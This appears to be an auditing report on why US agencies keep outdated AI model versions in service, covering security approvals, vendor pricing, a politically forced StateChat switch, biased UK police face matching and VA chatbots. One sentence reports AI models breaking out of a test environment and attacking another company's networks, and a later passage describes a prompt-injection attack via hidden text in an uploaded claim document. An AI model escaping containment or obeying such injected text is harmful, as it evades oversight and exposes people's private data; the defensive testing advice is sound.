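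Agencies face almost the same planning problem with AI models. An agency can launch a new model without setting a date for switching off the old one, as the IRS did with some of its systems. GAO's three elements would also work for a model version, so the plan would need dates, a description of the testing and other work, and an account of what happens to the old version and any copies.

Staffing problems and the need for uninterrupted service partly apply to AI models too. Replacing a chatbot's model doesn't require learning a programming language from 1959, but the agency may lose the people who wrote the chatbot's instructions or know which questions it used to get wrong. If the chatbot went down for a week, claimants could phone instead. A model that sorts claims is harder to take offline, more like the Individual Master File, especially if other systems use its output.

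The biggest difference between old software and hosted AI models is what happens when the vendor withdraws them. When a software company ends support for a program that an agency runs itself, the security fixes stop but the program usually keeps working. In 2017, OPM's inspector general found that the agency was still using many pieces of unsupported hardware and software. A hosted model stops working when its provider retires it. If each version lasts Microsoft's usual 18 months, an agency could go through six or more versions before HHS replaces its one old system.

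The record on legacy software is therefore a poor guide to how long a hosted model will stay in use, and it offers little help with the opposite danger, that an agency will be forced to move to a version it hasn't tested. It is a much better guide to models without an enforced end date, which are self-hosted models and embedded models whose files the vendor or contractor holds.

GAO looks for old programming languages, missing vendor support and known security holes, but an AI model could have none of these and still give wrong or biased answers. Isolating the model from the internet, which helped with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's old computers, would not help here because staff would still act on its output. An agency that ranked its AI models by these criteria could put a model with a known bias at the bottom of its replacement list.

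## What keeps an old AI model in service

An agency may have good or bad reasons to keep using an old hosted model until its end date, and may then move to a replacement that is also old. Auditors need to know why an agency is using an old model because the fixes differ. For example, extra money won't help an agency whose cloud offers nothing newer, and a faster security review won't help if the agency has nobody to test the new model.

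### Waiting for security approval

An agency usually needs FedRAMP's approval of the cloud service as well as its own authorization. FedRAMP approves services at a Low, Moderate or High level, depending on how sensitive the data is. This approval used to be very slow. A company could need months or even years just to find an agency willing to sponsor its review, according to FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* Peter Guerra of Oracle said that as his company kept adding AI services to its commercial cloud, each one had to join the FedRAMP queue.

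The wait for the leading models is now much shorter. Microsoft won High approval for its OpenAI service in Azure Government in August 2024 (Virtualization Review, *Azure OpenAI (GPT-4o) Chases Other Cloud AI Services with Federal Security Approval*), 17 months after GPT-4's release. In July 2026, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise one day after the public release (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). The same models reached Azure Government on 9 September (Microsoft, *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in its commercial cloud and in GovCloud, its cloud for US government customers, on the same day (AWS, 2026).

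| Model | Public release | Government service | Approved or available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Azure Government, FedRAMP High | August 2024 | About 17 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Azure Government, FedRAMP High | August 2024 | About 3 months |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise, FedRAMP Moderate | 10 July 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Azure Government | 9 September 2026 | 62 days |
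| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 1 September 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Claude for Government, FedRAMP High | By 9 September 2026 | 8 days at most |

These are flagship models from large vendors with strong incentives to get them to government quickly, so smaller vendors' gaps may be longer. The GPT-4 figure applies only to agencies that needed High approval in the separate government cloud. Microsoft's commercial cloud had received the same approval a year earlier.

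FedRAMP's priority route for AI probably shortened the first approval, but it missed its target. When the route opened in August 2025, a company had to be able to meet the requirements within two months of acceptance. ChatGPT Enterprise's review began that September, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*, and OpenAI planned to finish the Low level by early November. On 31 December, GSA still expected the first three Low approvals in January, according to its *AI in Action* (2025). OpenAI announced Moderate approval on 27 April 2026, about seven months after the review began, while under the old rules a company could have spent that long looking for a sponsor.

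The priority route cannot explain the shortest gap in the table, however, because Fable 5.1 runs in GovCloud on Amazon Bedrock, which received High approval in mid-2024, a year before the route existed. The larger gain comes from approving a whole service, because the vendor can then add a new model without repeating the full process. The vendor still has to install the model, which is probably why Azure Government customers waited 62 days for GPT-5.6 even though the service had been approved for two years. New features can also arrive late. OpenAI acknowledges a gap between its FedRAMP and commercial products and says it is narrowing that gap.

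An agency's own approval can take longer than the vendor's. ChatGPT was due to launch on the Pentagon's AI platform in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026) but arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). High-level authorization for StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, took about a year (State Department, *Department of State Generative AI Playbook*, 2026).

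FedRAMP reviews only data protection, its former acting director Brian Conrad told FedScoop, so faster approval does not mean that anyone has tested the model. Former employees told ProPublica that the programme, which has lost much of its support staff, is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says FedRAMP has stronger oversight and accountability than before. An agency may also have good reason to wait until a new model has been in public use for a few weeks. Nextgov/FCW reported that in July 2026 several OpenAI models, including one from the GPT-5.6 series, broke out of a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

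An auditor can find the source of a delay with three dates: the model's public release, the day it appeared in a service the agency already uses, and the day staff could start using it. The vendor and FedRAMP are responsible for the time between the first two dates, and the agency for the time between the last two. HHS staff got GPT-5.6 in late July, so the department accounted for two to three weeks of the delay. If a newer model is already available in an agency's approved cloud but staff can't use it, something other than FedRAMP is causing the delay. If the cause is the agency's own security review, the agency can authorize the service once and then review each new version as a change, with a deadline.

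### Fewer models to choose from

Microsoft told FedScoop that government customers could reach more than 1,800 models through its AI Foundry. But in spring 2026, it listed five OpenAI models for generating text that were available to agencies that had to stay inside Azure Government: gpt-5.1, gpt-4.1, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, o3-mini and gpt-4o. Only gpt-5.1 had come out in the previous eleven months, and its training data stopped in September 2024. The training data for gpt-4o and o3-mini stopped in October 2023.

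A short list can mean that the official replacement is old too. Gpt-4.1 was almost 18 months old on the day gpt-4o was due to retire, yet Microsoft suggested it as the replacement even though gpt-5.1 was on the same government schedule. Microsoft does not explain the choice, but gpt-4.1 may need fewer changes to an existing tool than gpt-5.1, a reasoning model that can work through a problem before it answers and has a setting for how much it does so.

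The retirement dates also give managers a reason to choose the older model. Microsoft plans to retire gpt-5.1 from Azure Government in May 2027, five months before gpt-4.1, even though gpt-4.1 came out seven months earlier. A manager who wanted to put off the next migration for as long as possible would therefore pick gpt-4.1. That is a sensible choice if gpt-4.1 does the job well, but the manager should have test results showing that it does.

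Even the same model version can be less capable in a government cloud. GPT-4.1 can take in about a million tokens (pieces of text) at once, but Microsoft's standard government deployments limit it to 128,000. The benefits chatbot could therefore handle a very long handbook when a contractor tests it in the commercial cloud, but fail in the government cloud.

Vendors may attach extra conditions to their newest models. According to AWS, Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", so additional policies on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever customers use it. AWS and Anthropic have built a scheme that will let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control. An agency that cannot accept the extra conditions and does not qualify for the scheme would have to choose an older model.

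An auditor can tell whether an agency lacked a choice by checking which models its cloud offered on the day it switched. An agency that switched from gpt-4o to gpt-4.1 in June 2026 could have picked gpt-5.1, and by mid-September it could also have picked GPT-5.6. If nothing newer was available, the agency needs access to a second approved cloud or vendor. GSA's shared platform, USAi, could help because it gives agencies models from several providers and evaluations for choosing among them.

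### Work built around one version

The contractor behind the benefits chatbot spent months adjusting its instructions until gpt-4o stopped giving claimants wrong deadlines. Another version may follow those instructions differently, so someone would have to repeat the tests and perhaps rewrite the instructions. Managers who remember how long this took have a reason to avoid doing it again.

StateChat shows how much work an agency can put into one tool. The State Department's playbook divides the job into seven stages. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, lists how long they take: two to three years for data and AI strategy, four to six months each for the first two test versions, four to six weeks for the launch, and more than a year for later work. The department checked each major version for technical faults, answer quality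 and usefulness to staff. It also had independent testers examine ten categories of risk. The federal Technology Modernization Fund invested $18.2 million, and the tool has reached 62,000 employees, according to the fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*.

Most of that work carries over to a new model. The security authorization, the connections to diplomatic cables and the staff training belong largely to the platform, which the State Department designed as a shared service that could support many tools. Staff have built more than 120 projects on it. The parts tied to a particular model are the instructions, the performance tests and any custom tools that depend on how it behaves. An agency that counts the whole project as work needed to switch models is therefore overstating that work, probably by a lot.

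Some technical work does have to be redone when an agency replaces a model. Many chatbots search an agency's documents with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages similar to a question. Numbers from one embedding model do not work with another, and Microsoft warns that customers who leave text-embedding-ada-002, whose training data ended in 2021, must process all their documents again. That is a strong reason to keep the old model, but it can serve some users poorly. On a test of searching in many languages, ada-002 scored 31.4 and its successor text-embedding-3-large scored 54.9. The gap was much smaller on a test of English tasks, 61.0 against 64.6. An agency that tested its search only in English could easily conclude that the upgrade was not worth the work, while claimants who wrote in Spanish kept getting worse results.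 Since a chatbot can get a new text model and keep its old embedding model, an auditor should ask about both.

Staff habits can take longer to change than the model itself. When the Pentagon began removing Claude from its classified networks, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that technicians could swap one model for another in minutes but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. These habits can be rational, since staff may know which questions the old model gets wrong and check those answers more carefully. Staff may also prefer an old version for worse reasons, as British police did with a face-matching setting that gave them more leads.

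Auditors may find that managers who are protecting past work tend to cite the whole project's cost but cannot list which items depend on the old version. This problem calls for a file of the current instructions and a fixed set of test questions with approved answers, which the agency can run on every new version during the overlap period. When habit is the cause, staff keep choosing the old version after a newer one appears on the menu. That calls for training, a date for removing the old option, and asking staff what they think it does better.

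### Too few people to test the successor

Testing a model takes people who understand both AI and the agency's work. The StateChat team included data scientists, security analysts, testing specialists and a product owner, who set the requirements that testers checked each new function against. To find enough expertise, the State Department also drew on three federal fellowship programmes, two universities and four major AI laboratories. A small benefits office could not assemble such a team for each new release.

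Staff shortages can also stop work that an agency used to do, such as the inventory reviews that the IRS suspended. An agency in that position probably won't have anyone free to compare two versions of a chatbot, so it keeps the old one. If the host then upgrades the chatbot automatically, the agency ends up using a version it hasn't tested.

The clearest sign that a shortage of testing staff is keeping an old model in service is a planned replacement with no named tester or test date. Another is that only the contractor knows how the chatbot's instructions work, so the agency depends on the firm whose product it is supposed to test. The playbook advises agencies to secure hiring authority and funding early and to train existing staff, but that can take years. In the meantime, an agency can borrow testers from another agency, use shared evaluations such as those on USAi, or run fewer AI tools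 so its staff can test each one properly.

### Low prices that end

In 2025 the Trump administration arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, according to ProPublica, which compared these offers to an earlier one from Microsoft. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft gave government customers a security upgrade that was free for a limited time. Agencies that installed it found it costly and cumbersome to switch to a competitor, so they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees when the free period ended. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration at the time.

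The special price for ChatGPT Enterprise was due to end on 30 September 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. Under the new agreement, agencies get a 50% discount on usage, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment, according to GSA. The discount runs until OpenAI's agreement ends on 31 December 2028. These terms tie agencies down less than Microsoft's offer did, because an agency can leave without paying a penalty. It would still have to retrain staff, rebuild tools, get another vendor approved and go through procurement again. GAO found that an ordinary award can take two years.

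A low price ties an agency to a vendor, but the agency can still use that vendor's latest model. The low price can keep an old model in service indirectly. If the vendor's new version is worse at a particular job, an agency with no alternative may stay on the old one until it is retired. Paying by use can also discourage upgrades, because newer versions often cost more and the difference now appears in every bill. GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly if agencies do not monitor them.

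When an agency renews a contract after a discount, an auditor should check the file for a quote from another vendor and an estimate of what leaving would cost. If the file has neither, the agency has probably not considered leaving. The agency can get both before the discount ends, set usage limits, and compare what the old and new versions cost to complete a whole task. A more expensive model that answers a claimant correctly the first time may cost less overall than a cheaper one that sends the claimant to the phone line.

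### When politics removes the newer model

On 27 February 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump issued an order against the company. The State Department then moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. The department switched because of the order, not because of how well either model worked. Claude's training data ran to June 2025 and GPT-4.1's to May 2024, so the switch made StateChat's built-in knowledge 13 months older, as Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) noted.

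That is a real loss for diplomats. A model trained on data only up to May 2024 did not learn in training that Donald Trump won that year's presidential election. StateChat can partly fill this gap with recent cables and internal reports, but users have to know that a newer document exists before they can ask about it. The training date does not indicate how well a model reasons or how often it makes mistakes, so it cannot show which of the two models was better for the department's work.

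The State Department may not have had a much newer option. The most recent OpenAI model on Azure Government's spring list, gpt-5.1, had training data up to September 2024, nine months behind Claude's. GPT-4.1 may have been the model that was already working and approved, although the department has not explained its choice. A political order can exclude one vendor and leave an agency with only the models its government cloud offers.

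The switch was also fast. State told employees who had built their own tools on Claude to move them to another vendor's model by 6 March, a week after the order. That speed supports the point that most of the work on StateChat went into the platform. The deadline also left little time for the layered testing that the department describes in its playbook, and Nextgov/FCW's account of the switch mentions no tests of GPT-4.1.

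The model StateChat now runs on is not public. In the March memo, State told staff that "for now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI" and promised more information later, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The department's July playbook does not name the current model, and neither does the modernization fund's account of the project or the description of an October webcast with StateChat's product owner in Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. If the department gets GPT-4.1 through Azure Government, it could keep the model until October 2027. It could also have moved to a newer model without announcing it. The department's inspector general could find out with a cloud query and ask for the test results at the same time.

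The ban may also matter less than it did in March. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was offering Fable 5.1 to agencies on its own government platform, and that some civilian agencies were more receptive to the company even as its legal fight with the Pentagon continued. An agency that switched in a hurry may still be using its stopgap model long after the reason for switching has weakened.

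An auditor can recognize a stopgap forced by an order from three signs: the agency switched models days after the order, the replacement is older than the model it replaced, and the agency adopted it "for now" without setting an end date. The agency must obey a lawful order, but it can prepare by keeping a second vendor's model approved and tested. It can also set an end date for any stopgap on the day it goes into service.

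### Matching signs to remedies

More than one row may apply to the same model.

| What the auditor finds | Likely pressure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version has been in the agency's approved cloud for months, and its security review is unfinished | Security approval | Authorize the service once, then review each version as a change with a deadline |
| The replacement was old, and the agency's cloud had nothing newer on the day of the move | Limited choice | Get access to a second approved cloud or a shared platform |
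| Managers cite the whole project's cost but cannot list what depends on the version | Past work | Keep instructions and test questions on file; include the embedding model |
| Staff choose the old version although the menu has a newer one | Staff habits | Ask what it does better, train staff and set a removal date |
| The successor has no named tester or test date | Scarce experts | Borrow testers, use shared evaluations or run fewer AI tools |
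| The renewal file has no rival quote and no estimate of the cost of leaving | Introductory prices | Get both before the discount ends |
| The switch followed a political order by days, with no test results and no end date | Political exclusion | Keep a second vendor's model approved and tested; give every stopgap an end date |

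## Measuring the harm of a model with known flaws

To measure how an old model harms people, an auditor needs its error rate, a count of how often staff use it, and some record of what happens after an error. Agencies rarely have all three. British police have come closest, with face-matching software that forces kept using after an independent laboratory had measured its bias.

### Face-matching software from 2020

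The Police National Database pools records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and from other agencies, including Police Scotland. Officers with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can compare it with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the interior ministry's account of the laboratory tests. The software lists the stored faces that look most like the suspect. A trained operator checks the list and passes any convincing candidate to the investigating officer.

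The Home Office bought the software from Cognitec, a German company. The police version, FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, dates from 2020, and Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The company has an interest in saying so, but tests by NIST, the US standards agency, also suggest improvement. For the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, Cognitec's rate of confusing two different people fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. The 2024 algorithm falls between those in versions 5.5 and 5.9, so these figures don't show exactly how much an upgrade would have helped the police.

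### What the laboratory found

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test version 5.5. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. For the database, it used about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the volunteer, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914, it contained none, so any candidate the software returned was the wrong person.

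Much depends on the threshold, the similarity score a stored face must reach before the software returns it. A higher threshold removes wrong candidates, but also some right ones. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It is therefore very good at finding people who are in the database, at least from clear photographs. The trouble starts when the suspect isn't there. These are the rates in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025):

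| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong candidate: all suspects | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
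| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who isn't in the database returns somebody else about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for a White woman. The person at risk from this mistake is the one whose old custody photograph came up, not the suspect. That person is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the suspect. Young people are also at greater risk. At the same threshold, the error rate was 5.2% for suspects aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

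Press reports said the software was almost 100 times more likely to return a wrong match for Black women than for White women. That is accurate at a threshold of 0.8, but a ratio alone can mislead. At 0.7 the ratio is only about five to one, but far more Black women are at risk because nearly three quarters of searches for them return a wrong match. Auditors should record the rate for each group rather than the ratio, along with the size of each group. The 9.9% rate for Black women at 0.8 comes from a sample of 60 and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 15%, both far above the rate for White women.

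The laboratory's photographs were much better than most police images, with the face in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more people to confuse with the suspect. At any threshold, the real system probably returns more wrong candidates than the table shows and misses more of the right ones. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reported that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face matching.

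### The stricter threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from police documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the following month.

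At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting would have produced leads in about 10,500 fewer searches. The documents describe a "once effective tactic" that now gave results of limited benefit. In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database said it had gone back to the old threshold to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, thought convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

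The disagreement depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. The published figures don't separate correct leads from wrong ones, and a search counts toward the 56% whether the candidate is the suspect or a stranger. If most of the lost leads pointed to strangers, the stricter setting saved officers time and spared innocent people, but if most pointed to suspects, it let offenders go unidentified.

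The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office has said that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that was true at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.75, borderline at 0.8 and false at 0.85. Forces are therefore probably using a threshold of 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

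### Safeguards and a wrongful arrest

The police and the Home Office rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine any match and treat it as intelligence that needs other evidence before anyone acts on it. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to look into the safeguards. But the laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show how many wrong candidates the reviewers catch.

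By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton over a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reported that police held him for almost ten hours. He said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021.

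Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, but denied that it was unlawful, saying officers had compared the faces themselves. If bias did cause the arrest, the officers' comparison failed to catch the software's error. An officer then told him there was no need to raise the case as a wider lesson, since a national review of the technology was already under way. An auditor who counted only the incidents reported upward could have missed this one.

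The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some did too little checking before they acted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian story. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. The safeguard that police chiefs cited when they restored the old threshold was therefore weaker in practice than it was supposed to be.

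### The regulator and the replacement

In *Police*, the policing minister, Jones (2026), told Parliament that the laboratory had shared initial findings with the Home Office in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. The Home Office did not publish the results until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had heard about them only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, said that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

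The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarity and later audited five police forces' use of facial recognition. It made 107 recommendations, including checks for accuracy and bias, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police had already chosen to pause its live facial recognition, which scans crowds in real time, after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

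The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, as part of a £26 million national system. When the laboratory tested the replacement on the same volunteers' photographs, it found everyone who was in the database and returned no wrong candidates for any group over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. With clear photographs, police would no longer have to miss matches to avoid wrong leads.

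Progress has been slow. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational testing early in 2026. In March 2026 Jones still said testing would happen "in the coming months", and that the results would inform any decision to roll the system out. That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary, in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), when forces would fully adopt the new algorithm and whether they would have to use its unbiased settings. In November the inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that forces were still using Cognitec's algorithm more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

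### Wrong leads against lost matches

An auditor can use the laboratory's rates to estimate the harm each threshold causes. This example assumes 25,000 searches a month, split between groups in the same proportions as the arrests in the laboratory's report. It also assumes that half the suspects have a photograph in the database, which is a guess. Since the police keep their thresholds secret, it compares 0.8 with 0.9.

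For each group, the number of wrong leads is the number of suspects who aren't in the database multiplied by the wrong-candidate rate. The number of lost matches is the number who are in the database multiplied by the drop in the share found. For Asian men, 905 searches for suspects who aren't in the database, at a wrong-candidate rate of 5.3%, give 48 wrong leads. Another 905 searches for suspects who are in it give five lost matches when the share found drops from 99.6% to 99.0%.

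| Suspect's group | Searches a month | Wrong leads at 0.8 | Wrong leads at 0.9 | Matches lost by moving to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 170 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Asian men | 1,810 | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| Black women | 250 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Black men | 2,150 | 4 | 0 | 171 |
| White women | 3,330 | 2 | 0 | 108 |
| White men | 17,290 | 0 | 0 | 718 |
| **Total** | **25,000** | **69** | **0** | **1,016** |

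The police have a case on these numbers. The stricter threshold prevents 69 wrong leads but loses 1,016 correct ones, so it is justified only if a wrong lead is about 15 times as harmful as a lost match, or more. That could be true, since police may find a missed suspect some other way, while a wrong lead can result in an innocent person being jailed. The harm is also very uneven, with Asian and Black suspects accounting for less than a fifth of the searches but 67 of the 69 wrong leads.

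The result is sensitive to the guesses. If only about 6% of suspects were in the database, the wrong leads and the lost matches would be roughly equal in number. The choice of threshold matters even more, as the same calculation shows for all five settings:

| Threshold | Wrong leads a month | Matches lost, compared with 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,742 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 467 | 58 |
| 0.80 | 69 | 117 |
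| 0.85 | 5 | 343 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1,133 |

If forces were using a setting of 0.7, moving to 0.8 would prevent almost 1,700 wrong leads a month and lose only 117 matches. Going from 0.85 to 0.9 would prevent five wrong leads and lose 790 matches. A police chief who rejected the strictest setting could still reasonably choose one in between.

Delay adds to the harm. At this pace, forces would have run about 625,000 searches from October 2024 to November 2026, producing about 1,700 wrong leads at a threshold of 0.8, or more than 43,000 at 0.7. Most of these leads would probably have gone no further than an operator's screen, but counting them would require knowing the threshold and following up the leads.

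The example also doesn't match the real searches. When the threshold rises to 0.9, the share of searches returning a candidate falls from 50% to 45% in the example, but the real share fell from 56% to 14%. The system evidently performs very differently on real images than on the laboratory's, so the police need results from their own searches. They could take a few hundred leads that the stricter setting would have removed and record, by group, which ones later evidence confirmed and which led officers to an innocent person.

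### Chatbots in veterans' health care

Unlike the British police, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics, has no error rate for its widely used chatbots. Staff may enter patient information into two general-purpose tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) found that neither could search the web at the time, so their knowledge was not current. VHA later said that Copilot Chat could now search the web. The findings concern the tools rather than the model versions behind them, but the lack of an error rate would also hide harm from an outdated version.

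VA could not measure how much clinical work staff did with the tools, so inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing care.

VA did not label either tool high-impact. It did give that label to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the notes, and so had to test and monitor it under M-25-21. Many of the shared prompts did much the same job. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages and a chatbot writes new text. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that a VA official said clinicians use AI only for support and staff always make the decisions about care. That offers some protection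 when the clinician who reads the summary also knows the patient, but much less when another doctor relies on the note a year later.

The inspectors cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. If those are rates per sentence, 1,000 sentences would contain about seven of these serious inventions. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. VA can't use these figures alone to estimate the harm from its own chatbots, because error rates depend heavily on the prompt and VA doesn't know how many notes the chatbots have helped to write.

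It also can't find those notes, because nothing in a patient's record shows that AI helped write it. Suppose a chatbot leaves a drug reaction out of a summary, and months later another doctor prescribes that drug. The hospital would probably report a medication error, and nobody would connect it to the chatbot. VHA's patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. Staff had no AI category to choose when they filed a report, but an agency could easily present the search result as a clean record. VHA's patient safety center had asked for an AI category in 2025 but hadn't received a formal decision. After the inspectors raised concerns, VA agreed to track AI-related incidents and set a target date of April 2027.

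The inspector general could take a random sample of recent notes, ask the people who wrote them whether they used a chatbot, and have clinicians compare the AI-assisted notes with other records of the visit. If 300 AI-assisted notes contained no serious errors, the true rate would probably be below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a clean sample only about one time in 20. A clean sample of 30 would be very weak evidence that the rate is that low.

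### Other ways an old version can fail

Police in New South Wales, Australia, used a Cognitec facial recognition algorithm from 2011 until early 2025 without ever paying for support or updates, and turned down repeated offers from the company, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police face questions on use of facial recognition algorithm from 2011*. The force would not say why it stopped using the algorithm. Information Age's *NSW Police switch off Cognitec facial recognition* reports that it stopped shortly after criticism of the software's bias and an audit warning about facial recognition, though Biometric Update reported that cost may have been the main reason.

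The British police have also missed fixes by staying on version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. Cognitec later completely replaced the part that finds a face in a picture. In the British tests, the laboratory reran 28 searches by hand after odd results, some because version 5.5 couldn't find the eyes or had picked up a small face in the background. A newer version might have avoided some of those errors. In October 2025, Cognitec (2025) announced another release, trained on a more diverse set of faces to reduce bias further. When auditors find a frozen version, they should ask the vendor for the release notes of every later version and check whether any fix matches a flaw that users have reported.

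**Stale knowledge.** The benefits chatbot runs on gpt-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. The handbook should supply newer rules, but the chatbot may fail to find the right page or may mix old and new rules in one answer. The agency can measure this with 50 questions whose correct answers have changed since then, asked once with the handbook connected and once without it. Wrong answers with the handbook connected are the ones claimants could receive. If many answers are wrong only without the handbook, the chatbot depends on it, and a search failure would quickly harm claimants. Web search also helps only when the model uses it and finds the right source.

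**Manipulated inputs.** A claimant could upload a document with hidden text that tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal another person's details. An older version is probably easier to trick, because attackers keep finding and sharing new methods while its weights stay the same. The host may add filters around the model and can improve them without changing the model itself. A newer version may not be safer, particularly if the agency also lets it do more, such as change a claimant's address. The agency should run the same attacks on the old version and its proposed replacement, with the same filters and permissions, and count how many succeed against each.

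## Deciding whether to replace, stop or keep the model

A flaw in an old model version is a reason to look for something better, but the newer version may have the same flaw or a new one. An agency can check by giving both versions the same work. It can then replace the old version, stop using it, or keep it for a limited time. For high-impact AI, OMB's rules limit these options.

### The side-by-side test

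The agency collects real questions or cases and has its own experts approve the right answers. It runs both versions of the model on every question or case with the same instructions, documents and settings, so that any difference comes from the model. Graders score the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The agency then breaks down the scores by the groups of people the answers affect.

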